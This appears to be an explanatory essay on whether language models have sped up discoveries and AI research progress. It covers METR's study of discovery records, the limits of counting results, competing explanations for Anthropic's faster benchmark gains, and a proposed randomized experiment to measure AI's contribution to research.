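Benchmarks can drift away from the work people care about, so some METR researchers have looked at discoveries. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, dated August 2026 in METR's list of research notes, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. These records have an advantage over benchmarks because a developer cannot train a model on the answer to a problem nobody has solved.

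But the number of discoveries depends on use as well as capability. Suppose a model finds a security flaw in 2% of the programs it examines. People who use it to check 1,000 programs a month will find 20 flaws, and if they start checking 10,000 they will find 200, a tenfold increase with no improvement in the model. Discoveries could also surge when a new model first works through a stock of old, fairly easy problems, then fall once it has solved them.

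Counting has the opposite weakness in mathematics, where one result may matter more than a thousand others. In a report of 5 December 2026, Techkoll lists an AI model's disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous question about the shapes of spaces. A yearly tally of theorems would count it once. Because a proof either works or fails, a mathematician would also see no sign that a model was steadily getting closer to such a result. Discovery records are therefore most useful alongside figures for how many people were looking, how much computing power they used and how hard the problems were.

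### What would identify the cause

The published figures are stronger evidence that something changed than of what caused the change. Each company provides one short series of scores, and many things changed at the same time. As dprkay points out, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes named hiring as the main reason, or one of the two main reasons, for faster progress. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, which the report identifies only as a factor other than AI.

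The four explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic was late to reasoning training, its slope should stay the same or decline as reinforcement learning uses up the available computing power. If Mythos caused a one-off jump, the slope should fall back until Anthropic trains a still larger model. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. Only AI research automation should make progress keep accelerating as the models improve, unless a shortage of chips or something else holds it back.

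It will take time to see the difference. If Anthropic's slope rose from 29 to 35 points a year and each score were typically off by 2 points, even two models released a year apart would give only weak evidence of the change. Benchmark makers also respond to new models by writing harder tests. dprkay suspects this may make combined indexes tend toward straight lines, which would make a gradual acceleration even harder to detect.

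An experiment inside an AI company could be more informative because it would measure AI's contribution directly, rather than inferring it from the date of a bend in a chart. The company could randomly assign some research teams its newest model and others the model from a year earlier, give each team the same number of chips, and compare how much they improved a standard training run over several months. METR's trials with programmers used a similar method for individual tasks.
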